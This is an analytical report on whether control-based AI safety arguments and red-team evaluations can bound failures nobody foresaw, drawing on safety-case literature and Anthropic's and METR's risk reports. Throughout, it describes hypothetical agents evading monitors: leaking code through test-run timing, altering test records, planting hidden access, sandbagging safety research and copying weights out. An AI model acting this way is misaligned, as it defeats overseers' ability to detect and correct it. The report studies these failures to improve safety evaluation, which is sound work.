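# Can control-based AI safety arguments cover failures nobody foresaw?

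## What a control-based safety argument claims

A control-based safety argument is one way for an AI developer to justify running a powerful system. The developer argues that the safeguards around the model, such as software that watches its actions or limits on what it can reach, would prevent unacceptable harm even if the model were trying to cause it. The developer does not try to show that the model means well. The evidence comes mostly from tests in which a red team of people or models plays the hostile model and tries to defeat the safeguards.

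A control-based argument doesn't rely on the model having good motives. Its tests might also seem to protect against failures nobody foresaw, because an attacker who is free to try anything may find weaknesses that no analyst had written down. But somebody has to decide before the tests which results count as bad, and that decision looks much like a list of foreseen dangers. Control arguments are a kind of safety case, an older type of document that helps in judging whether the tests can cover unforeseen failures.

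### Safety cases and the burden of proof

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. This definition is based on a British defence standard, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) quotes in describing its own research on safety cases. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety cases formally entered the British nuclear industry in 1965. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally followed fixed design rules to assure safety. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system, and safety cases spread as the alternative.

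Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, applied the idea to the most capable general-purpose models. They divide a safety case into four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough". In their example, the system must have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The arguments and evidence must show that the system meets the objectives, and the scope specifies the conditions under which the case holds. The example scope allows for a year of improvement in the software and prompts around the model. If actual progress exceeds that, the developer has to write a new case. The system counts as unsafe until the argument succeeds. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly think they do.

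*Affirmative safety* (2024) builds its proposal to governments on that presumption of danger. Developers of high-risk AI would have to make a proactive case that their activities keep risk below a threshold. Critics who suspect that a model is dangerous would not have to describe how the disaster would unfold, and the lack of such a description would no longer count in the developer's favour. Regulators would still list categories of risk and set a threshold for each. The paper's illustrative table has eight rows, with thresholds such as 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. One row covers major national security threats that the other categories miss. Its threshold is also 1 in 100,000, but it is hard to see what evidence would support a number for threats that the row does not describe.

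Even for the described rows, "below a threshold" is still more a form of argument than a calculation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that the thresholds companies have published so far are largely qualitative or refer to what a model can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes starting from expected harm instead, but derives only a minimum threshold for cyber risk, with important quantitative uncertainties. For biological risk, it lacks a key input, experts' estimates of how much a model helps at each stage of an attack.

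Demands that AI companies show their products are safe are now part of ordinary politics. A European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in September 2026 that companies must prove that citizens can use their services safely, according to Dünya's *AB'den yapay zeka şirketlerine net mesaj*. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists pre-release safety evidence among the gaps in the country's rules. A draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took to US lawmakers in October 2026 would instead require the government to identify a specific danger before blocking a release. The government would have to determine that the model imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human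 control, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The bill would also make developers test their models and publish the findings.

### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the safety arguments a developer could make into four categories and illustrates them with a robber and a diamond.

An inability argument is like saying that a robber could not steal a diamond under any circumstances because he is an infant who cannot walk yet. The AI equivalent is a model too weak to cause a catastrophe even with every restriction removed. A control argument is like saying that the robber is able to steal but is in jail. A trustworthiness argument is like saying that the robber is free but won't steal the diamond because he is firmly committed to obeying the law. In a deference argument, the owner hires a security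 service and relies on its manager's judgment that the diamond is safe. Similarly, a developer might one day rely on a credible AI adviser's judgment about other AI systems.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through these arguments roughly in order as models improved. In March 2024 they wrote that AI systems seemed utterly incapable of causing the outcomes that worried them. By November 2026 the Commons committee was describing agents that had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems, so it is now much harder to argue inability for the strongest models. On the 2024 account, trustworthiness arguments probably need fundamental research advances before developers can rely on them much. Control arguments come between these two, which explains much of the interest in them.

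A control argument also differs from the other three in assuming that some of the models and users involved are pursuing their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe, and in relying on restrictions to stop them. An inability argument also considers what hostile actors might attempt, but it doesn't rely on safeguards. A trustworthiness argument tries to show that there is no such hostility, and a deference argument leaves the question to an adviser. Assuming the worst has a practical advantage because nobody has to find out what the model wants, which current science cannot yet do well.

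The supposition covers only the parts of the system that the developer has labelled untrustworthy. If a second model monitors the first, the developer may count the monitor as reliable, but Clymer and colleagues note that this needs its own trustworthiness argument. The restrictions also have to stay in place around the model. Anyone who stole the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, could run it without safeguards.

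### What a control evaluation measures

A control evaluation supplies the evidence for the argument. The developer builds a setting that resembles the real deployment and installs the safeguards it intends to use, and the red team provides a hostile stand-in for the model. Before the runs begin, the evaluators choose which bad results they will count. They then measure the rate at which the stand-in brings about one of those results over many attempts. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, published by AISI in 2025) outlines the resulting argument, using a hypothetical agent inside an AI company as a worked example.

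Clymer and colleagues show how a rate of this kind could feed an estimate of risk. Suppose a developer would withdraw all its systems after catching one serious attempt. Write *s* for the chance that a single attempt succeeds and *c* for the chance that the safeguards catch it. The attempt may also fizzle out unnoticed, with probability 1 − *s* − *c*, in which case the model can try again. If attempts are independent, the chance that one succeeds before the developer catches any is

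*s* + (1 − *s* − *c*)*s* + (1 − *s* − *c*)²*s* + … = *s* / (*s* + *c*).

In a made-up example, if 1 percent of attempts succeed and 60 percent end in capture, the chance of a success before the first capture is 1 in 61, or about 1.6 percent. If the safeguards catch only 9 percent of attempts, that chance rises to 10 percent, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed. The overall risk is this chance multiplied by the chance that the model makes any competent attempt at all. Clymer and colleagues add that real attempts would not be independent, because a model that fails unnoticed learns something about the safeguards. They suggest giving the attacker some practice runs before measuring.

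Both *s* and *c* are only as reliable as the red team. According to AISI, a failed search for weaknesses is reassuring only if there is separate reason to think the searchers were capable and had an incentive to succeed. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) sets a stricter requirement for manipulation, that the red team's attacks must set an upper bound on what the model could do. This becomes difficult to justify once models are comparable to human experts. *s* also includes only the kinds of harm the evaluators thought to count, so an attack that does some other kind of harm is not recorded as a success. Unless a safeguard happens to catch it, that attack is counted in 1 − *s* − *c*, along with the attempts that came to nothing.

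Safety engineers start from hazards, so they would ask where the list of bad results came from. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) criticises AI writers for often using "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. In this report, a scored outcome is a bad result that a control evaluation is set up to detect and count. A pathway is a described route from a model's behaviour to serious harm, like those developers list in their risk reports. Anthropic's report of August 2026 lists eight, as summarised in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. In one of them, a model plants hidden access in code to help a later misaligned model, meaning one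 that acts on aims or reasoning its developers would reject.

An AI agent with permission to change a bank's payment software is a hazard. A hidden flaw that the red team manages to insert into a test copy of that software is a scored outcome, and an account of how such a flaw would lead to disaster is a pathway.

The ISO/IEC guide says that "safe" means protected from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm", and that the public misunderstands it to mean protected from all hazards. On that reading, no safety case in any industry promises much about a hazard that nobody has recognised. Feakins and colleagues place hazard identification at the base of any safety case. They think AI safety cases rely too heavily on the absence of bad results in tests just before release. They draw a comparison with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their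 development. A record of test flights without a crash is only part of the argument that an aircraft is safe. A red team's failure to break the safeguards is the same kind of evidence as those test flights, however hard the team tried.

### Four ways a failure can be unforeseen

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that classical safety cases depend on known failure modes and well-specified system boundaries, whereas developers discover what an AI model can do only after training it. This gives developers reason to expect failures they did not foresee. But "a failure nobody foresaw" can mean several things, which the debate about control tends to conflate. The distinctions that follow are new to this report, and their only purpose is to keep the later arguments separate.

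The example throughout is an AI coding agent at a hypothetical software company. The agent reads bug reports, edits the company's code and runs tests on it. This example is realistic because Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into Anthropic's production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). A second model reads every command the agent issues, and an engineer reviews whatever the second model flags. The company has run a control evaluation that scored two outcomes, confidential code leaving the company and a hidden flaw entering the product, and the red team rarely achieved either.

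Now suppose the agent smuggles code out by encoding it in how long its test runs take, which an outside accomplice can read on a public status page. Leaked code was on the list, but nobody had considered this way of leaking it. This is an unforeseen method, a new way of reaching a bad outcome that is already on the list.

Suppose instead that the agent alters old test records that managers use to decide whether a product is safe to sell. No code has leaked and the product has no new flaw, so the evaluators would not have counted this as a failure even if the red team had had the same idea. Here the outcome is unforeseen, because the list does not include this kind of harm.

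The agent might also get stuck on a bug and post a long extract of confidential code to a public help forum, because programmers go there for help. This outcome is on the list and the method is very crude, but the evaluation did not include an agent that does this while trying to be useful. In this sense, a cause is unforeseen if it leads to harm without the hostile intent the argument assumes.

A failure may also come from an unforeseen setting, meaning a real deployment that differs from the tested one in a way nobody noticed. For example, the second model read every command during the test, but in the live system an engineer had set it to skip some commands when traffic is heavy, and the evaluators didn't know. Clymer and colleagues discuss a similar problem called distribution shift, a systematic difference between the evaluation and deployment environments. They treat it mainly as a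 threat to trustworthiness arguments, because a model may behave differently in a new environment. Such a difference can also weaken a safeguard when the model's behavior hasn't changed.

One incident can have unforeseen answers to several of these four questions. If an agent wipes the test records while freeing disk space during a busy hour, the outcome, the cause and the setting are all unforeseen. Because these questions are separate, a general claim that control covers the unknown is too vague to assess. A red team that is free to choose its approach might be very good at finding new methods, and the evaluators could still miss a new kind of harm.

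An evaluation can also be useful against a failure without predicting it, if it gives good grounds for an upper limit on how likely the harm is or how bad it could get. For which of the four failures can a control evaluation support such a limit, and under what conditions?

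## The case that adversarial testing covers routes nobody has named

To test whether code can leak from a company, an evaluator only has to recognise leaked code when it turns up outside. A red team can search for ways to get it there, so the evaluator doesn't need to list them in advance. Supporters of control can therefore argue that their tests cover unforeseen methods of reaching an outcome the evaluator has listed.

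### How the argument works

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes control evaluations as an extension of the red teaming that developers already do for misuse. The red team has a goal but no prescribed method. The full argument then has four steps:

1. The evaluator fixes a bad outcome and a way of recognising it, and leaves the method open.
2. The red team searches freely for methods and runs the best one it finds many times. Call its success rate *r*.
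3. The red team is at least as good as the model at finding methods, so the model has no method that would succeed more often than *r*.
4. A hostile model would therefore succeed at a rate of at most *r*, whatever method it chose.

The conclusion extends to methods nobody has named, because step 3 compares success rates rather than methods. The red team doesn't have to find the method the model would use, as long as it finds one that works at least as well.

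The coding agent described earlier smuggles out code by varying how long its test runs take. Suppose the red team never thinks of this but finds that it can hide code in error reports, which works in 2 of every 100 attempts. That measured rate of 2 percent covers the timing trick if the trick would have worked once in 100 attempts. But if it would have worked 30 times in 100, the measured rate is far too low, and the test results would not reveal the mistake.

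In *AI Control Safety Cases*, a talk about work at AISI, Korbak (2025) accepted this requirement when an audience member raised it. Ideally the red team would find every strategy, or at least some that are as effective as the best one, so its search should be more or less exhaustive. Korbak's example was a claim that an agent has at most a 1 percent chance of leaking sensitive data. In that example, treating the measured rate as an upper limit on the real risk also depended on the developer deploying the same safeguards it tested and extrapolating cautiously from the test to a much larger deployment.

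Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams "will inevitably miss threat vectors", and ask only that they be competitive with the model at finding them. They give three reasons to think a red team could be: it has private knowledge of the safeguards, can revise its attacks more easily and can use AI assistance. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) explains that a red team can learn from a failed attack and try again, whereas a real model would probably get caught after its first failure. Even so, the paper identifies no reliable way to demonstrate that a red team is more capable than the model, and leaves open whether this could be true at all for sufficiently capable systems.

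### The comparison with cryptography

Cryptographers have the same problem and have found a way to cover attacks nobody has thought of. Goldreich (2019) points out in *On the Foundations of Cryptography* that attackers start work after the designer has finished and will try something the designer didn't envision. It therefore makes little sense to assume anything about their strategy, and the designer can justify only an assumption about how much computing they can do.

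Definitions of security in this tradition usually have the following form:

For every feasible attacker, the probability that the attacker succeeds is negligible.

"Feasible" usually means that the attacker's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, where *n* sets the level of security, such as the length of a key. "Negligible" means that, for every positive polynomial *p*, the probability is below 1/*p*(*n*) once *n* is large enough. An attack with a negligible chance of success is still unlikely to work after a feasible number of tries.

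A typical proof starts from the assumption that some feasible attacker can break the scheme. The cryptographer then shows how to turn that attacker into a way to solve a problem that researchers believe is infeasible, such as reversing a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to undo. If the problem really is infeasible, no such attacker exists. The conversion works however the attacker operates, so the proof covers methods that nobody has imagined.

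Control evaluations also aim for a conclusion about every attacker of a certain strength, but their evidence covers only the attacks that the red team found and ran. There is no known way to turn an arbitrary model that can beat the safeguards into a solution to a famous unsolved problem. The step from the attacks found to all possible attacks therefore has to rest on the claim that the red team searches for attacks as well as the model does.

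Cryptography also rests on an unproved assumption. Goldreich concedes that nobody can prove that one-way functions exist, and justifies assuming they do by citing the combined beliefs of hundreds or thousands of researchers. But that assumption is simple to state, and many schemes share it. The assumption that a red team is at least as good as the model is new for each model and each red team, and few people get the chance to refute it before the developer deploys the model.

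Cryptographic definitions also rely less on listing bad outcomes than control evaluations do. Goldreich calls the attempt to list all undesired situations "infeasible and prone to error". The designer instead describes an imaginary ideal system and requires the real one to behave like it. A software company can't easily describe a coding agent's ideal behaviour this way, so its evaluators choose outcomes to score. Whether they are then listing hazards again is a separate dispute.

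Even a security proof covers only what its definition describes. Koblitz and Menezes (2011), in *Another Look at Security Definitions*, argue that logically elegant definitions still leave out many types of attack. If a definition gives attackers only the encrypted messages, the proof doesn't cover an attacker who also measures how long the computer takes to encrypt them. Red teams have an advantage here because they attack working software, and might find a timing leak that every formal description of the software left out.

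### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the red team runs 300 independent trials of its most promising method of leaking code, and none succeeds. If the method's true success rate is *p*, the probability of 300 failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This probability is 5 percent when *p* is about 1 percent and smaller when *p* is higher, so the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 1 percent.

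For *n* clean trials, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication from a procedure, for samples of more than 30 patients.

The limit holds only for the method that the red team tested. Another method has its own success rate, and running the first one 300 times doesn't measure it. Kaur (2026) similarly warns, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, adapting each to the result of the last, has run one trial of the search, not a hundred. To repeat the search independently, somebody else has to start from the beginning, sharing nothing with the first expert.

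This way of counting weakens the argument from open-ended search, which depends on how good the searches are. If three separate red teams each spend a month attacking the safeguards and all three fail to break them, the same arithmetic gives a 95 percent upper limit of 63 percent on the chance that another team of the same quality would succeed. A developer can run one method 300 times fairly cheaply, but it will struggle to hire 300 red teams.

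The 300 trials may also be less independent than they look. If the evaluators wrote 12 test tasks and made 25 variants of each, results within each group of variants will probably be similar. With a modest correlation of 0.1 within groups, the standard correction, which Kaur treats as an approximation, divides the number of trials by 3.4. That leaves the equivalent of about 88 independent trials and raises the limit from 1 percent to about 3.4 percent.

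Even a well-established limit for each scored outcome leaves part of the risk unmeasured. Suppose the software company wants to show that a hostile agent would have less than a 5 percent chance of causing serious harm in a year of use. It scores leaked code, hidden flaws in the product and, newly added to its list, destroyed backups. For simplicity, suppose each trial represents a whole year and the tests support a limit of 1 percent for each outcome. The chance that at least one happens is then at most the sum of the three limits, 3 percent, even if the outcomes tend to occur together.

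That leaves 2 percentage points for the remainder, the risk from routes that aren't on any list. The trials didn't measure the remainder, so the company has to show by some other means that it is below 2 percent.

Adding the limits this way is too cautious. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several rule-of-three limits compounds their pessimism. Suppose the company ran 300 independent trials for each outcome and all 900 were clean. If the true rates added up to 3 percent, the chance of that record would be less than 1 in 8,000. A joint calculation gives a 95 percent limit of about 1 percent for all three outcomes together. The company could then allow almost 4 percent for the remainder, but it would still need separate evidence that the remainder is that small.

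### The conditions

A developer can at least partly measure how strong its red team is. Kaur recommends a positive control, a case in which the evaluators know the danger is present. For safeguards, this could mean secretly planting a serious weakness in them and recording how often red teams get past them. The developer also needs to know how often the same kind of team succeeds when the safeguards are acceptable.

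In one of Kaur's illustrations, testing teams succeed 90 percent of the time against safeguards with a serious weakness and 10 percent of the time against acceptable ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds of a serious weakness by nine, and three independent failures divide them by 729. Knowing these rates makes the failures much better evidence than the count alone. If the teams instead succeed 85 percent of the time against acceptable safeguards, one failure divides the odds by only 1.5.

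Planted weaknesses are a fairly good test of open-ended search, because the red team isn't told where to look. But people invented these weaknesses, so a team might find nearly all the ones its colleagues can devise and still miss one that only the model would discover. The 90 percent figure may therefore be too high for methods nobody has thought of, which are the ones that matter here.

Red teams also need a reason to try hard. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) cites large payments for getting past the safeguards as evidence that its hypothetical red team is competent and motivated. It uses the team's results to set a conservative limit on risk for the following month. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* suggests using red teamers who own no stock in the developer, because finding flaws can delay a release. But incentives don't guarantee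 success. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls red teaming a pillar of AI risk assessment, but notes that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities and that red teaming is especially hard when several agents interact.

The test setting has to offer the same opportunities for attack as the real one, but it doesn't have to look real to the hostile stand-in, which the red team has set up to attack regardless. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking the two settings, a clean test puts no limit on harm in deployment. Suppose the software company's live monitor skips some commands in heavy traffic, and the company never tested the agent under those conditions. The agent could then succeed every time traffic is heavy, and the test record would still be clean.

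Deployment conditions that match the tests at first may also change. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* mentions that human reviewers may become less vigilant after long periods without incidents, and recommends regular simulated attacks to keep them alert. It also suggests letting the red team continue to propose attacks after deployment, with a judge who could pause or restrict the system. An attack method discovered late can then still count against the safety case, if the red team finds it before the model uses it.

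Evaluators also have to recognise successful attacks. If they notice only half of the successful leaks, 300 apparently clean trials put an upper bound of about 2 percent on the true rate, instead of 1. Successes are harder to recognise when the method is new. An evaluator who looks for stolen code in outgoing files would record the timing trick as a failed attack, even though the accomplice had received everything. Human red teamers can report their own successes, which helps when they understand the attack.

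Finally, the developer has to allow for the possibility that the argument itself is wrong. Suppose it is 90 percent confident that its red team searches as well as the model, and that the measured limit is 1 percent if so. If the red team is worse than the model, the test supplies no limit, and in the worst case the model always succeeds. The overall limit is then

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%.

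Nearly all of this comes from doubt about the red team, so running more trials would barely reduce the total. To get it below 5 percent, the developer would have to reduce that doubt to about 4 percent or find evidence that even a superior attacker would often fail.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask developers how confident they are in their main claim, or at least which parts of the case are weakest. Google DeepMind's safety case, which argued that a model was unable to scheme, did not include this information. For safety-critical systems, the paper also recommends assessing any remaining doubts and having someone accept the risk. The same recommendations should apply to a control argument, particularly to its claim about the red team.

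### Very rare failures

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined how much a failure-free record can show about very rare failures. The most frequently quoted requirement at the time was for civil aircraft, at less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and watches a system run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is then

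*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure there is an even chance of another 1,000. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours would require first observing a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. Observers can reach high confidence sooner only if they were already very confident before the test, and they would need good reasons for that.

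Proposed limits for AI can be just as demanding. Buhl and colleagues give an example objective of one in ten million per year. By the rule of three, showing directly that a system meets it would take about 30 million trials without a failure, even if each trial faithfully represented a year of use.

Adversarial testing does avoid some of this difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini were considering software that runs normally until something goes wrong, whereas a red team makes the attack happen in every trial. Anthropic (2024), in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, expresses the difference with a simple identity:

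P(misaligned and catastrophe) = P(misaligned) × P(catastrophe, given misaligned).

Control evaluations address the second factor. If a developer had good evidence that the first factor was at most 1 in 1,000, a 1 percent limit on the second would limit the combined risk to 1 in 100,000. But a developer with no evidence about the model's motives has to set the first factor to 1, so the limit on the combined risk is 1 percent.

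### Safety margins and AI red teams

Supporters can reply that a developer can offer more evidence than a count of trials in which nothing went wrong. Clymer and colleagues recommend demonstrating a margin of safety, for example by showing that the model fails even at much easier versions of a dangerous task. A control evaluation can create a similar margin by giving the red team more help than the model would have. If a team that fully understands the safeguards and has practiced extensively still fails, a somewhat weaker attacker will probably fail too.

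How well adversarial testing covers unnamed routes depends on whether attacks get harder gradually. Engineers can design a structure for heavier loads than it will ever carry, and then expect it to survive ordinary ones. Littlewood and Strigini object that this reasoning requires continuity and an identifiable kind of stress, and that software normally has neither. Software fails because of specific, non-obvious combinations of events. A safety margin therefore protects fairly well against a slightly better version of a known attack, but much less against an odd combination that nobody has tried.

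AI red teams could run hundreds of campaigns where a developer could afford only a few human teams, and they might find methods that people would miss. But campaigns that all use copies of one model probably share its blind spots, so the developer couldn't count them as fully independent. A red-team model strong enough to match the one under test might also be untrustworthy and withhold its best attacks. Korbak conceded in 2025 that, without research breakthroughs, human red teams could not discover all the strategies available to a superintelligent system.

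Clymer and colleagues thought a developer might still be able to justify its red team for AI that automates half of cognitive work, but perhaps not for systems whose output people can no longer reliably check. They added that a model with superhuman output wouldn't necessarily make superhuman plans for evading safeguards, because it can't spend all its computing power on such plans. A questioner at Korbak's talk made a similar point about uneven abilities. Red teaming might remain useful after models overtake people in general, but a model could also find strategies beyond the red team's reach well before then. For the coding agent, the relevant comparison is skill at getting code past the safeguards, where a model could surpass its red team while remaining worse than people at most other work.

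## The case that lists of outcomes bring enumeration back

The software company's evaluators would not have counted altered test records as a failure, however easily the red team had altered them. This is the basis of a general objection to control arguments. With open-ended search, evaluators don't have to list methods, but they still have to list outcomes, and they can only do that by thinking about what might go wrong, as hazard analysts have always done.

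Paying the red team for each scored outcome can make the problem worse. The team then has little reason to spend a week on test records, so nobody searches for the unlisted harms.

### Lists in the safeguards and lists in the test

The agent's permissions, the monitors' instructions and the test environment also introduce lists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has examples of all three where it describes how the company supervised its coding agent, Claude Code, internally.

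Claude Code usually asks users to approve a command unless it starts with an entry on their list of allowed commands. The list contains only commands considered harmless, so anything nobody thought about needs approval. This protects well against the unforeseen if the person approving is alert. But Anthropic found this review weak against even simple attempts to make a malicious command look relevant, probably because users almost never see one. Most users also let the agent change code and run tests without asking. The remaining danger is in commands that people wrongly believe are harmless. For example, the agent that leaks code through the timing of its test runs needs only permission to run tests.

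For more than 90 percent of employees, a second model checked at least 10 percent of Claude Code's edits and commands for misaligned actions. In an early evaluation, this monitor caught 91 percent of 187 simulated attacks. It also caught all five real transcripts that staff had edited to follow some of the pathways in Anthropic's previous report. Both results show how well the monitor detects attacks that somebody had already imagined.

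METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a related difficulty in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors on its own dataset of model behaviours, but dropped the idea after consulting Anthropic's researchers because those behaviours did not closely match the ones the monitors were meant to detect.

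A gap in a monitor's instructions doesn't by itself invalidate a control evaluation, because the red team attacks the monitor as it is. If the team finds that the monitor ignores one way of leaking code, the measured attack success rate goes up. The same is true of gaps in the permissions, provided the red team has the same permissions as the live agent. The list of scored outcomes and the test environment are different because they determine what the evaluation can measure, so gaps in them don't raise the success rate.

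Evaluators choose which databases, tools, people and other agents to copy into the test environment. An attack that depends on something they left out can't happen in the test. Anthropic acknowledged in February that its automatic monitors did not cover every internal use of its models, and that it had not tested the monitors end to end. It knows even less about how its customers use the models. In its pilot sabotage report, Anthropic (2025) noted that customers can connect Claude to whatever powerful tools they like and won't always say what those tools can do. A developer can't copy those settings into a test beforehand.

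### Nine pathways become eight

The pathways in developers' risk reports are real lists of this kind. The reports also rely on evidence about the model's goals and the limits of its abilities, so they are not pure control arguments. But their pathways, like scored outcomes, determine which harms the argument has to address.

The pilot report, published in October 2025, assessed whether misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4 might contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In February 2026 Anthropic published a company-wide risk report and a *Sabotage Risk Report* that covered only its newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The two reports have nearly identical sections on sabotage by that model. The table lists the pathways and how much Anthropic thought monitoring and related safeguards reduced the risk from each.

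| Pathway | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent deliberate underperformance on safety research | Weak | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hidden access in code, for later misaligned models | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoned training data for future models | Moderate | Moderate |
| Leaks that damage the developer | Weak | Not listed |
| Copying a model's weights to an outside server and operating independently | Strong | Moderate |
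| A lasting unauthorised copy running inside the company | Weak | Weak |
| Sabotage of research at other AI developers | Moderate | Moderate |
| Sabotage of decisions in major governments | Moderate | Weak |

In February, Anthropic dropped the leaks pathway without merging it into another, and added no new pathways. Copying model weights to an outside server is still listed, but none of the eight pathways covers publishing strategy documents or internal messages.

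In October Anthropic had called leaks the least well mitigated of the nine pathways and the most likely to cause a significant incident. Leaking takes little skill, and even a few leaks could do serious damage. Opus 4 had leaked nothing in 110 simulated runs, ten in each of 11 scenarios, but Anthropic still considered its own monitoring too patchy to offer much assurance.

Dropping the pathway could be reasonable, because leaks contribute to catastrophe only indirectly, and only if Anthropic's success makes an AI catastrophe less likely. The pilot report describes their expected contribution as much smaller than that of more direct pathways. But the February discussion of the pathways gives no reason for the change. Evaluators who scored only the outcomes on the February list would not count a leaked strategy memo, even though leaking one was no harder than before.

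Anthropic also revised some of the pathways it kept. The February descriptions of targeted sabotage and hidden access in code add the possibility that the model talks engineers out of their suspicions. The pathway about copied weights now includes the risk that criminals could steal the weights from a poorly secured outside server. These changes add methods and consequences to outcomes that were already on the list.

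Anthropic justified both lists in almost the same words. It called the pathways "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each would give reasonably high assurance overall. The pathways are intermediate outcomes that could make a catastrophe possible. Anthropic expected the "overwhelming majority" of the risk it was assessing to pass through one of them or a similar pathway that the same safeguards would address.

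A list of intermediate outcomes can cover more than a list of disasters. Suppose a model could cause a disaster nobody has imagined, but only after setting up an unauthorised copy of itself. Preventing the copy would then prevent the disaster, so the disaster itself doesn't have to be on the list.

The weak part of this justification is the word "similar". Somebody has to think of a new pathway before anyone can judge whether it resembles the old ones. Anthropic conceded in both lists that nobody understands the range of possible pathways deeply, but it made different claims about the unlisted ones. In October it aimed to show that its evidence could support a case against any severe sabotage pathway. In February it claimed that the eight pathways, together with others that have similar risk factors and safeguards, cover "the vast majority of relevant risk". (The August 2026 report makes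 a separate argument that the risk from unlisted pathways is low.)

Even covering the vast majority of the risk may not be enough. Suppose the covered pathways account for 95 percent of the risk before any safeguards, and the safeguards cut that part a hundredfold but do nothing about the rest. The total risk falls to 5.95 percent of the original, about a 17-fold reduction instead of a 100-fold one, and about 84 percent of what remains comes from pathways that nobody listed.

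Anthropic also deliberately excluded some harms. The pilot report leaves out sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and code that passes particular tests without solving the problem. The pilot report and the standalone February report both exclude cases where intentional harm by people plays a central role. The February reports' description of the threat includes innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but their overall conclusion is still about misaligned actions.

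The company-wide report adds automated research and two kinds of chemical or biological weapons production as categories of catastrophic risk. Anthropic prioritized likely, very damaging threats in which AI plays a clear role. It gave lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there is a specific reason to think AI will change the pattern. This is a sensible way to divide limited attention, and Anthropic argues that safeguards against a few priority threats often protect partly against others. But judging threats by their history counts against harms with no precedent, which are probably the ones analysts are most likely to miss.

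A list of pathways can also influence how staff respond when something odd happens. Anthropic said it was less likely to investigate failures that are rarer and have "no clear path to catastrophe". The first sign of an unlisted pathway would probably look like one of these failures.

### What the outside reviews checked

METR agreed with Anthropic's claim that low risk on all nine pathways means low sabotage risk overall. In a table in its review of the pilot report, it marked both the reasoning and the information for this claim as sufficient. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), completed in March, gives the same marks to the same claim about eight pathways. Neither review explains this judgment further.

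The March review doesn't mention the missing leaks pathway, but it classes another omission as a significant issue. METR wanted the conclusion to be conditional on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, a condition it said the pilot report had included. METR may have thought that dropping leaks made no difference, since it had agreed in 2025 that they contributed little catastrophic risk. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but METR reports only one rewording at Anthropic's request, on a different subject.

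In 2025 METR objected that Anthropic's descriptions of the two pathways about safety research paid too little attention to "steering". A model could slow a team down by influencing what the team studies, even if the model carried out each experiment properly. METR rated this a minor issue. In February Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring would probably work less well when a model suggests hypotheses or interprets results.

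In an earlier version of its 2026 review, METR objected that Anthropic had limited its overall assessment to use inside the company. METR pointed out that misaligned behaviour might spread between copies of the model outside the company and then reach copies inside it, and said Anthropic seemed to have "assumed away" this possibility. METR dropped the objection, which it had rated minor, after Anthropic revised its report.

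METR found a scenario missing from another part of the company-wide report. The section on automated research argued that the model was far from being able to fully automate the work. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), this overlooked the possibility that AI would substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it.

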